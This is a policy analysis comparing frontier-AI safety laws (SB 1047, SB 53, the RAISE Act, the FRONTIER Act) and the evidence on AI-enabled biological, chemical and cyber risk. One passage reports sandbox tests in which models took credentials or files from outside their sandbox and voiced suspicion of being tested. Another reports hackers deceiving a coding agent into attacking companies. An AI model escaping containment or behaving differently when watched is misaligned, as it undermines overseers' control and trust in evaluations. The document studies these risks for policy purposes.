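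Outsiders can check only part of this work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports and found that all of them were weak on examples of the test material and on details of how testers had prompted the models. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor prompting. Companies' risk thresholds are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

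### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack takes place on a computer and requires no lab work, such as keeping cells alive, so a test of hacking ability can come much closer to a real attack than a quiz about biological viruses can.

In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI calls a model critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI unveiled on 3 September, was the first model to reach that level.

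Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 software flaws that had already been published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because the flaws were public, the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them. Evidence from working software is more persuasive. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws in the Firefox browser.

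Mozilla was using the model to repair its browser, and each round of work left fewer flaws for anyone to find. This makes the overall effect on security hard to estimate. Defenders benefit from the same skill as attackers, but only if they search first and install the repairs in time.

People have already used AI models in cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. In August 2026, hackers deceived another company's coding agent and used it to attack seven companies, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). These cases show that attackers find the tools useful. Neither is known to have come close to causing harm on the scale that the state laws address, and they do not establish that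 an attack could.

The state laws also cover models that attack or escape control without a person directing them. Anthropic has tested this by placing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, and giving them tasks, most of which they could complete only by getting out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

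### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Developers have focused their testing on biology. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the sections on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks together take up less than a page, while the biology section runs for about 12 pages and includes a trial with people. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels cover both chemical and biological weapons, but the detailed results it reports for them are mainly about biology.

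This emphasis is sensible. A pathogen can spread from person to person, so one successful release could kill far more people than the attacker reached directly. A chemical or radiological weapon harms only those exposed to the material. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, so advice removes a smaller share of the difficulty than it does for a biological weapon.

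Even so, the lack of published trials leaves a gap in the evidence for the state laws, which cover all four kinds of weapon. A chemical attack could injure 50 people without spreading, but a model's success in a biology test is only indirect evidence of what it can do in chemistry. The best justification for including chemical weapons is that a model able to guide complex laboratory work in one field can probably do so in another. Nobody has publicly tested this on a scale close to that of the Active Site trial.

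### The dispute over marginal risk

Much of the pathogen information a model can provide is already in journals, textbooks and online videos. In April 2026, biosecurity experts told The New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed answers about turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). New York's final law applies a version of this argument by excluding information available elsewhere.

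But finding scattered facts and putting them together takes skill. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting described "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer to a typed question and trying, probably without success, to assemble it from searches. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman, one of the experts in the Times report, said a chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask; a library does not do that. The results from Zhang and colleagues support Götting on planning and troubleshooting, because their control group had the whole internet and did far worse.

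Skeptics reply that lack of knowledge was never the main obstacle. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a weapon requires a long series of steps, most of them physical, and that every one must succeed. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of working, the project has less than a 1% chance of success. Help with one or two steps would still leave that chance very low.

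Olvera's arithmetic is right, but it also shows why a small improvement could matter. Suppose AI raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%. The project would still fail about 95% of the time, but it would be nearly six times as likely to succeed. Whether that is alarming depends on how many people try. Historically very few have, and those with the motive have rarely had the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give expertise to people who have only the motive. The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step, but a patient attacker could repeat failed steps.

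No public evidence establishes how many people would attempt an AI-enabled attack. Transformer notes that nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials or releasing a pathogen. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm from AI. Trials since then have narrowed the disagreement about what beginners can do, but not about how many attackers there will be.

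### How safeguards and open weights change the answer

Most of the biology trials deliberately used models with some or all of their safeguards off, so they measured what the model could do, which can differ greatly from what a member of the public could get from it. For example, Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable, which anyone can use, blocks high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

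Blocking dangerous requests also hinders legitimate science, because they can look just like ordinary research. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, it cut those blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Safeguards also vary in strength. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems refuse more than 90% of the high-risk requests, according to the report. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed, despite the models' safeguards. A safeguard that stops most requests can deter casual users, but a determined attacker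 can keep trying or switch to another company's product.

A METR author argues that a company can reasonably release a closed model before a long trial has finished, since it can tighten the safeguards later if the results are bad. That reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models. The developer can't recall the weights once they are published, so it has to make its main safety decisions before then.

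## Which harms and which developers the laws cover

The California and New York laws and the main federal bill are all meant to cover mass harm involving AI, but their scope differs. If hackers followed a chatbot's instructions to black out a power grid and caused $2 billion in damage, that would have been a critical harm under California's vetoed SB 1047. The California law now in force does not cover it, and New York's will not either.

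California's SB 1047 defined critical harm in four parts. New York's RAISE Act as passed, print B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had a shorter definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) then introduced the term "catastrophic risk", and the final RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), defines it in the same words. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses most of the same wording, with a few important changes. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a revised version on 19 November 2026, but no new bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

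| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Victims** | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured in a single incident | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured in a single incident |
| **Money** | At least $500 million in damage, adjusted for inflation; not available for CBRN weapons | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property in a single incident | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property in a single incident |
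| **Weapon clause** | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Assistance "not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon |
| **Cyber clause** | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | None | Cyberattacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Cyberattacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, plus help with a cyber weapon |
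| **Autonomous conduct** | Serious crimes by a model with limited human oversight | Serious crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
| **Causal test** | The model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | The developer's use, storage or release of the model caused or materially enabled the harm; extra conditions if a person inflicted it | A foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model will "materially contribute" to the harm | A foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model will "materially contribute" to the harm |
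| **Exclusions** | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere; other software to which the model added nothing material | None for public information | Information publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form; lawful federal activity; other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm | Information publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form; lawful federal activity; other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm |
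| **Catch-all** | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None | None | None |

In the row on autonomous conduct, "serious crimes" stands for any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

### Counting victims and damage

SB 1047 did not say how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties," so nobody could have known in advance whether 20 deaths or 200 injuries would be enough. New York's legislature set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries in 2025, but the final RAISE Act adopted California's lower threshold of more than 50. The final Act therefore covers smaller attacks than the original, although it is weaker in most other respects.

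The laws differ in which financial losses they count, as well as in their dollar thresholds. SB 1047 counted "damage" without saying what kind. The RAISE Act as passed counted damages to "rights in money or property". The current state laws count only damage to property or loss of it. Property includes intangible property, which may cover data, but much of the cost of a cyberattack is lost sales, overtime and repair work. A developer could argue that an attack reported as costing $1.2 billion destroyed far less than $1 billion of property. Neither the current state laws nor the FRONTIER Act counts a fall in the value of the victim's shares.

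SB 1047 would also have let the state add up the damage from a "series of cyberattacks". Under the current laws, ten thefts of $150 million each would count only if a court treated them as a "single incident", which neither statute defines.

SB 1047 also had a gap, because its weapon clause required mass casualties, however large the financial loss. If a radiological device had contaminated a port and closed it for years but hurt few people, the state would have had to rely on the bill's catch-all for "other grave harms", and the developer would have disputed what that meant. The current laws have no catch-all, but they apply the billion-dollar test to weapons as well as to other incidents, so they could cover the contaminated port.

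### How much the model has to contribute

A law on AI-enabled weapons has to distinguish a model that helped an attacker from one the attacker was using but that did not contribute to the attack. SB 1047 relied on the phrase "caused or materially enabled" but did not define it.

An earlier version of New York's 2025 bill, Senate print A, had a separate rule for harm inflicted by a person rather than by the model itself. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities had made it substantially "easier or more likely" for the person to inflict it. This is close to a test of uplift, because it compares an attacker who had the model with the same attacker without it.

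The legislature replaced that test before passing the bill. Under print B, the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. The attacker's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the harm had to be one that a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced.

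These ideas are familiar from negligence cases, and together they set a much higher bar than print A did. If one of a model's hundred million users made a nerve agent with its help, print A would have required the state to show that the help made a large difference. Print B would also have required it to show that such an attack was a probable consequence of releasing the model. The company could have replied that an attack was possible but not probable. The state would then have needed to identify a safeguard that would have worked.

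IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported that the AI Alliance, an industry group, argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products. Print B had largely met that objection for harm inflicted by a person, because it would not have counted an attack that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Its extra conditions for such harm did not apply to harm that a model caused by acting on its own.

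SB 53 and the final RAISE Act cover harm from CBRN weapons only if the model provides "expert-level assistance" and the developer's work on the model "materially contribute[s]" to the deaths, injuries or damage. Neither statute defines these phrases.

Expert-level advice may contribute nothing to an attack if a beginner can't put it into practice, which is one explanation for the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Basic help that makes a large difference is a more awkward case for the law. A model might teach someone laboratory technique that any second-year student knows, and this could be exactly what that person lacked. A plain reading of the clause leaves this help out because it isn't expert-level.

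The current test is still easier to meet than print B's. It requires a foreseeable risk, but the state doesn't have to show that a particular attacker's conduct was a probable result of the release, or that a better design would have prevented it. The earlier bills also defined critical harm as the injury or damage itself, whereas SB 53 and the final RAISE Act define a risk that a developer has to assess before anyone is hurt.

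### Information available elsewhere

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. The current laws exclude risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". Neither test is clearly stricter than the other.

The current laws exclude some material that SB 1047 would have counted, such as a procedure in an obscure foreign-language thesis, which is publicly accessible even though it may be beyond an ordinary person's reach. The words about similar form narrow the exclusion. If a model combines fragments from forty papers into a working plan that exists nowhere else, the exclusion should not protect that output, even though all the facts in it are public. SecureBio's Jasper Götting distinguished this kind of help from ordinary searching.

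The current laws also close a loophole in SB 1047, which compared a model's output with every source except models large enough for the bill to cover and their derivatives. A developer could have argued that information was already public because a smaller chatbot gave the same answer. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act exclude from the comparison every foundation model, their term for a general-purpose model of any size. A developer therefore can't defend its own model by showing that a rival's gives the same information.

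The RAISE Act as passed had no exclusion for public information, so a developer would have had to argue that its model could not have been a substantial factor in an attack if the attacker had the same instructions from a library book.

The FRONTIER Act includes the states' exclusion and adds a second test to the weapon clause, which covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". Read literally, this excludes anything a chatbot tells the general public, because that assistance is itself publicly available. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) uses the phrase "not otherwise publicly available", which is presumably what the drafters meant. The word "otherwise" would be worth adding to the bill, since a developer's lawyers will rely on the statute rather than the summary.

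### Three invented incidents

Suppose a man with a little training in chemistry gets a frontier model to guide him through making a toxic gas, which he releases in a railway station. Sixty people are seriously injured, but nobody dies.

Under SB 1047, lawyers would have argued about whether the attack's 60 injuries were mass casualties. "Casualties" ordinarily includes the injured, so the state would have had a decent case. Under the RAISE Act as passed, the attack would not have counted, because 60 injuries is below its threshold of 100.

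The attack meets the numerical test in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, so whether they cover it depends on what the model did. The model gave the man no expert-level help if he copied a recipe from a public forum and used the model to convert the units, but it probably did if it worked out why his first attempts had failed. The risk must also have been foreseeable, which would be easier to show against a developer whose own tests had shown that the model could help with such weapons. The FRONTIER Act would raise much the same questions, but the help would not have to be expert-level.

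Suppose a criminal gang attacks a regional electricity company. A frontier model writes the malicious code and instructions for using it, but gang members choose the target, check the work and launch each stage themselves. The attack causes $700 million in property damage and injures nobody.

SB 1047 would have covered this $700 million attack. The damage is well above the bill's $500 million threshold, even after a few years of inflation adjustments, the electricity supply is critical infrastructure, and the model gave precise instructions. If the gang had attacked a chain of clothes shops instead, the cyber clause would not have applied, and the state would have had to rely on the catch-all clause. Under both versions of the RAISE Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the amount of damage would be too low for the attack to qualify, whatever its other features.

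If the same attack causes $1.2 billion in damage, it meets the damage threshold in both bills. SB 1047 would have covered it for the same reasons. The RAISE Act as passed probably would not have, because it had no clause specifically on cyberattacks and its clause on autonomous crime required a model to act with no meaningful human intervention. Because the listed crimes included aiding and abetting, the attorney general could have argued that the model itself aided the gang and that no human intervened in how it answered. But the gang's repeated instructions look very much like human intervention.

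The cyberattack clauses in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act cover only attacks with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. They exclude an attack that a gang supervises, however much the model contributed and however large the loss.

The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the $1.2 billion attack because it treats help with a "cyber weapon" like help with a chemical weapon, even if a person directs every step. The bill's definitions section does not define "cyber weapon". Malicious code built to damage a power grid is an obvious example. An email that tricks an employee into giving up a password is much harder to call a weapon, although many expensive attacks start that way.

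### Where human oversight begins

Neither state defines "meaningful" oversight, and the definition will matter more as AI agents do more of the work. A hacker who gives an agent a one-line goal and leaves it to run overnight is hardly supervising the attack, so the current laws would probably cover it if the damage were high enough. A hacker who reads the agent's plan every morning and approves the next step is probably supervising it. If he only glances at the plan, it's hard to say. Oddly, the law is less likely to apply the more closely the attacker supervises the agent, even though the victims lose the same amount.

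SB 1047's clause on autonomous crime applied to AI acting with "limited" human oversight, and New York's print A had similar wording. Print B changed this to "no meaningful" intervention, a stricter test that the later texts kept. The earlier wording might well have covered the case of the hacker who approved each morning's plan.

The two state laws therefore cover cyberattacks least well, even though the evidence that models give dangerous help is strongest there. The laws count a model's expert help with a biological attack even if a person directs the whole attack, but they normally exclude a cyberattack that a person directs. SB 53's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the legislature's concerns, so the narrow cyberattack clause does not fully match the law's stated purpose. The simplest fix would be to add expert-level help with a cyberattack to the weapon clause, as the FRONTIER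 Act more or less does. Drafters would then have to account for security researchers, who ask models for much the same help as attackers do.

### Training cost, revenue and spending

Each of these texts sets its basic threshold at more than 10^26 operations used to train a model. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed also required the computing to cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. As computing gets cheaper, a cost test excludes new models that it would once have covered. If prices halved, a new model identical to one that cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million and would not be covered. New York counted only the cost of the final training run, not failed runs or early experiments.

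SB 53 and the final RAISE Act define a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations as a frontier model, regardless of how much the training cost.

Under the RAISE Act as passed, a "large developer" also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The sponsors designed the bill to spare start-ups and academic researchers, according to ASIS's *RAISE Act*. Opponents still complained about the burden on start-ups. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, replied that none of the 9,000 start-ups in question would have had to do anything. Under the bill's text, that is right for any company that hadn't passed the $100 million threshold.

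The current laws use the $500 million revenue threshold instead. A company below it that trains a frontier model is still a "frontier developer" with some basic duties. The threshold applies to the combined revenue of all companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation counts as large.

Revenue is a poor guide to how much a company spends on AI. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and spent $3 billion of it on training, while earning $100 million over three years, would not count as a large developer under the state laws. A supermarket group that trained one frontier model for $200 million would count as one because of its grocery sales.

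The FRONTIER Act would reverse both results by counting the start-up as a large developer but not the supermarket. To qualify, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Because the bill and the state laws both set a revenue condition, a company that spent $10 billion on a model but sold nothing would not be a large developer under either, even if it used the model intensively internally.

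An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act has no revenue condition for these developers. A rival House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, is narrower. It covers a system only if training it cost over $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. A model in its first months on sale would usually not be covered, nor would a model that its developer gives away.

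### Distilled and modified models

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it gains similar abilities with much less computing. The RAISE Act as passed covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. The earlier print A set no minimum cost for the distilled model itself.

The distillation clause covered more models but few additional companies, because a developer still had to have spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would not have been covered. The clause applied mainly to companies that train a very large model and then sell a cheaper version of it, often to many more customers.

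New York dropped a useful distillation clause from the final RAISE Act, and SB 53 has none either. Both laws count a developer's later changes to a model towards the threshold, but this rule usually doesn't cover distillation, because a distilled model is usually a new model with its own, much smaller training run. It will often fall below the threshold even if it can do most of what the original does. A large developer must therefore assess the original model but may have no duty to assess the distilled one.

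SB 1047 dealt with modified models in more detail. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. The original developer remained responsible for the risks of "derivatives", including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. On a literal reading, however, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was not a derivative, which left a gap because removing a model's safeguards normally costs far less than that. The bill did separately require the developer's testing procedure to consider later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

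The current laws have no separate category for models derived from other models. Under the most natural reading, a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because it has not itself used enough computing power to qualify. The company that trained the original model keeps its duties.

### Open-weight, foreign and academic developers

Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act exempts open-weight models. A risk counts if publishing the weights would materially contribute to mass harm. If someone else removes a published model's safeguards and uses it to make a weapon, the developer can't simply answer that it didn't make the change. The FRONTIER Act calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk when a model undergoes a "substantial modification", and it lists releasing the weights as an example. A company that first sold access to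 a model and later published its weights would therefore have to consider the risk again.

Open-weight developers' duties differ more because of the revenue tests than because of any exemption. A large technology company that publishes its weights has all the duties of a large developer, while a nonprofit or young company that publishes an equally capable model has only the basic ones.

The laws' definitions do not depend on a developer's nationality. New York's final law applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so its text covers a Chinese model that New Yorkers use. SB 53 has no such territorial clause, and its definition of a developer does not mention nationality. The FRONTIER Act covers entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". Even where a state's law covers a company with no American office, the state may not be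 able to enforce it.

New York has narrowed its academic exemption. The RAISE Act as passed exempted accredited colleges and universities anywhere, to the extent that they were doing academic research. The final Act exempts only those in New York State, along with Empire AI, a consortium of the state's research institutions. A Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model and made it available in New York would not be exempt.

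SB 53 has no academic exemption. Large research universities take in well over $500 million a year, so one that trained a frontier model could count as a large frontier developer because of its tuition and hospital income. For now this is mostly theoretical, because few universities could pay for a frontier training run.

### The objection that small models may be as dangerous

Newsom's objection about smaller, specialized models applies to every threshold based on computing power. His veto message warned that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security". If he was right, a law with such a threshold would focus public attention on the wrong models.

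Newsom named no such model in the message and cited no test of one. He complained there that the bill lacked an empirical basis, but his own claim about small models was a conjecture. The conjecture was still reasonable, and it has two versions that need different answers.

Specialized models, such as those that design proteins or drugs, can have worrying abilities without being large or general. In 2022, for example, a drug-design system generated potential chemical warfare agents. That experiment doesn't establish that a small model could cause a catastrophe on its own, because someone would still have to make and release the chemicals.

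SB 53, which Newsom signed, is worse at covering specialized AI models than SB 1047, which he vetoed. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as originally passed applied to any sufficiently large and expensive AI model. SB 53, the final RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act apply only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. SB 1047 could have covered an enormous model trained only on biological data, but SB 53 probably does not.

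The other version of the objection is that a fixed threshold may catch the first general-purpose model with a dangerous ability but miss later models that need less computing to match it. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that first appeared at 10^26 operations would need 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, an eighth of the legal threshold. Slower but steady improvement would have the same effect later. Distillation makes the problem more immediate, since it lets a developer pass on much of a large model's ability to another model without repeating the original training.

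Supporters of a computing threshold can answer that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. Watching those models gives governments warning before smaller ones gain the same abilities. That justifies starting with large models, but the warning only helps if somebody acts on it. A small open-weight model released two years later with the same ability could do as much damage as the large one.

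Another reply is that Newsom's preferred alternative, which looks at where and how people use a system, fits this risk badly. Critical decisions and sensitive data make sense to consider in a hospital or a bank, but planning an attack at home with a general chatbot may involve neither. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argued that the state should require developers to build such systems safely because it cannot enforce limits on what users do with them afterward. He called a focus on uses "the path of madness". That phrase is overheated, but his point about enforcement is sound for people who already intend to commit mass murder.

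A law could instead apply to any model that tests show has dangerous abilities. That would answer Newsom's objection most directly, but developers would have to run the tests before they knew whether the law covered them. Thousands of small firms and university laboratories might need to test harmless models for biological risk. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology, in its yearly review of the law's thresholds, to consider whether developers can determine before training if they are covered, whether the method for deciding coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria weigh against testing for dangerous abilities, which does badly on at least the first two. A count of operations does well on those two and tolerably on the third.

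New York's abandoned distillation clause was a less sweeping way to cover smaller models. SB 53's whistleblower provisions also cover some of them, because they use a separate definition of catastrophic risk that extends to all of a frontier developer's foundation models. An employee who assesses such risks can therefore report a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The provisions don't cover companies that have never trained a frontier model.

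How easily officials can change the threshold may eventually matter more than where it starts. SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower the computing thresholds by regulation every year, although the $100 million cost test would have stayed in place. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature. New York's regulator will likewise include any recommended changes to the law in a yearly report from 2028.

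The FRONTIER Act would let federal regulators raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". The one-way rule would protect small companies from a regulator who wants to expand the law. But if a model trained with 10^25 operations proved able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the regulator could not cover it until Congress amended the Act.

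## What developers must do before releasing a model

California lets a company release a new model even if the company's tests show that it could help someone grow a deadly virus. The company must follow its own published safety document and publish a summary of the test results. New York will have much the same rule from January 2027. Stricter bills in both states, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, would have banned a release that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and a court could have overruled the company's view of what was reasonable.

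### SB 1047 and reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) centered on a duty to take reasonable care. Under this standard, which comes from negligence law, courts ask what a careful company would have done in the defendant's place.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and tampering, including by skilled and well-funded attackers. The developer also had to be able to shut down the training run, the finished model and any modified copies under its control. This duty didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded, because the developer had no way to shut those down. Before shutting anything down, the developer had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure, since a power company or a hospital might depend on the model.

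The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol and publish it with sensitive parts removed. It chose the contents, but the protections had to satisfy its duty of reasonable care. The developer had to state its requirements clearly enough for an outsider to readily tell whether it had followed them. It also had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications and when it would order a full shutdown.

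Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add appropriate safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not legally release the model, or use it internally except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The court would also have compared the protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This comparison would have raised the standard as industry practice improved, but it would also have given a careless developer a partial excuse if its rivals were careless too. The bill made none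 of these factors conclusive.

From January 2026, an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked each developer every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. The statement would have had to include an assessment of the risk that the company's protocol was not enough to prevent a critical harm.

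SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that rent out very large computing clusters, those able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that fast reaches the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the provider would have had to record the customer's identity and means of payment, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. The provider would also have needed the ability to cut off the customer's access. These rules resemble banks' identity checks, and they would have helped the state find a developer that had not come forward. Neither SB 53 nor any version of the RAISE Act includes them.

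Under the bill, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations. The governor would have appointed five members: one expert each in CBRN weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and one person each from the AI industry and the open-source community. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four, including two academics. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry's member would presumably have come from a firm too small for the bill to cover.

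### The veto

Both houses passed the final bill at the end of August 2024. Its supporters included Bengio and Hinton, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

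Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed with its sponsor on some points. In the veto message that the California Governor's Office released, he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also rejected the view that California had no role in the national security implications of AI. Besides his objection about small models, he complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, and he wanted rules that could "keep pace with the technology itself".

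That last complaint doesn't fit SB 1047 very well, because what counts as reasonable care changes with knowledge and practice. The bill also required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year and consider current federal guidance, and it let a state agency update the computing thresholds. In his rebuttal, thezvi wrote that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That leaves out the bill's release ban, audits and shutdown requirement, but it fairly describes the law Newsom signed a year later.

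Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" and promised to keep working on AI regulation, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*.

### The RAISE Act as passed

New York's bill kept the limit on releases but omitted most of the related provisions, including the shutdown requirement, the board and the duties for computing providers. Under print B, the version that both houses passed, the duties began at deployment, not before training. By then the developer had to have a published protocol, replicable test records and "appropriate safeguards". It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in California, "deploy" included most in-house use.

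The protocol had to describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary by a supporter of the bill, points out that this left the developer almost free to decide what to write. A developer could have published a protocol admitting that it ran no tests, but the attorney general could then have sued it for lacking appropriate safeguards, even if nobody had been hurt. The commentary argues that the bill went to great lengths to spare companies any real cost and was "insufficient on its own".

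The legislature cut several duties from the bill before voting on it. Print A, an earlier version also from the New York State Senate, required annual independent audits and protected employees who reported dangers. It required a company training its first frontier model to write a protocol before starting. Like SB 1047, it also required protocols that an outsider could check the company against. Print B contains none of these provisions, so the audits and employee protections were already gone when the bill reached Governor Hochul, who later rewrote it.

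The narrower bill passed the Assembly by 119–22 and the Senate by 58–1, according to the party totals in *RTFB the RAISE Act*. IAPP reported that the AI Alliance still objected, calling the protocol "layers of busy work" that would distract developers from their existing safety work and predicting that companies would probably not offer advanced models in New York. Andreessen Horowitz had circulated a memo against the bill before the vote.

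### SB 53 and the company's own standard

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including how it decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. Other topics include outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company.

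The law sets no minimum for any of these. A developer has to explain its danger thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. The best argument for an implied minimum is that the law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that a document providing for no mitigation at all isn't a framework. That argument wouldn't work against a document that is merely weak.

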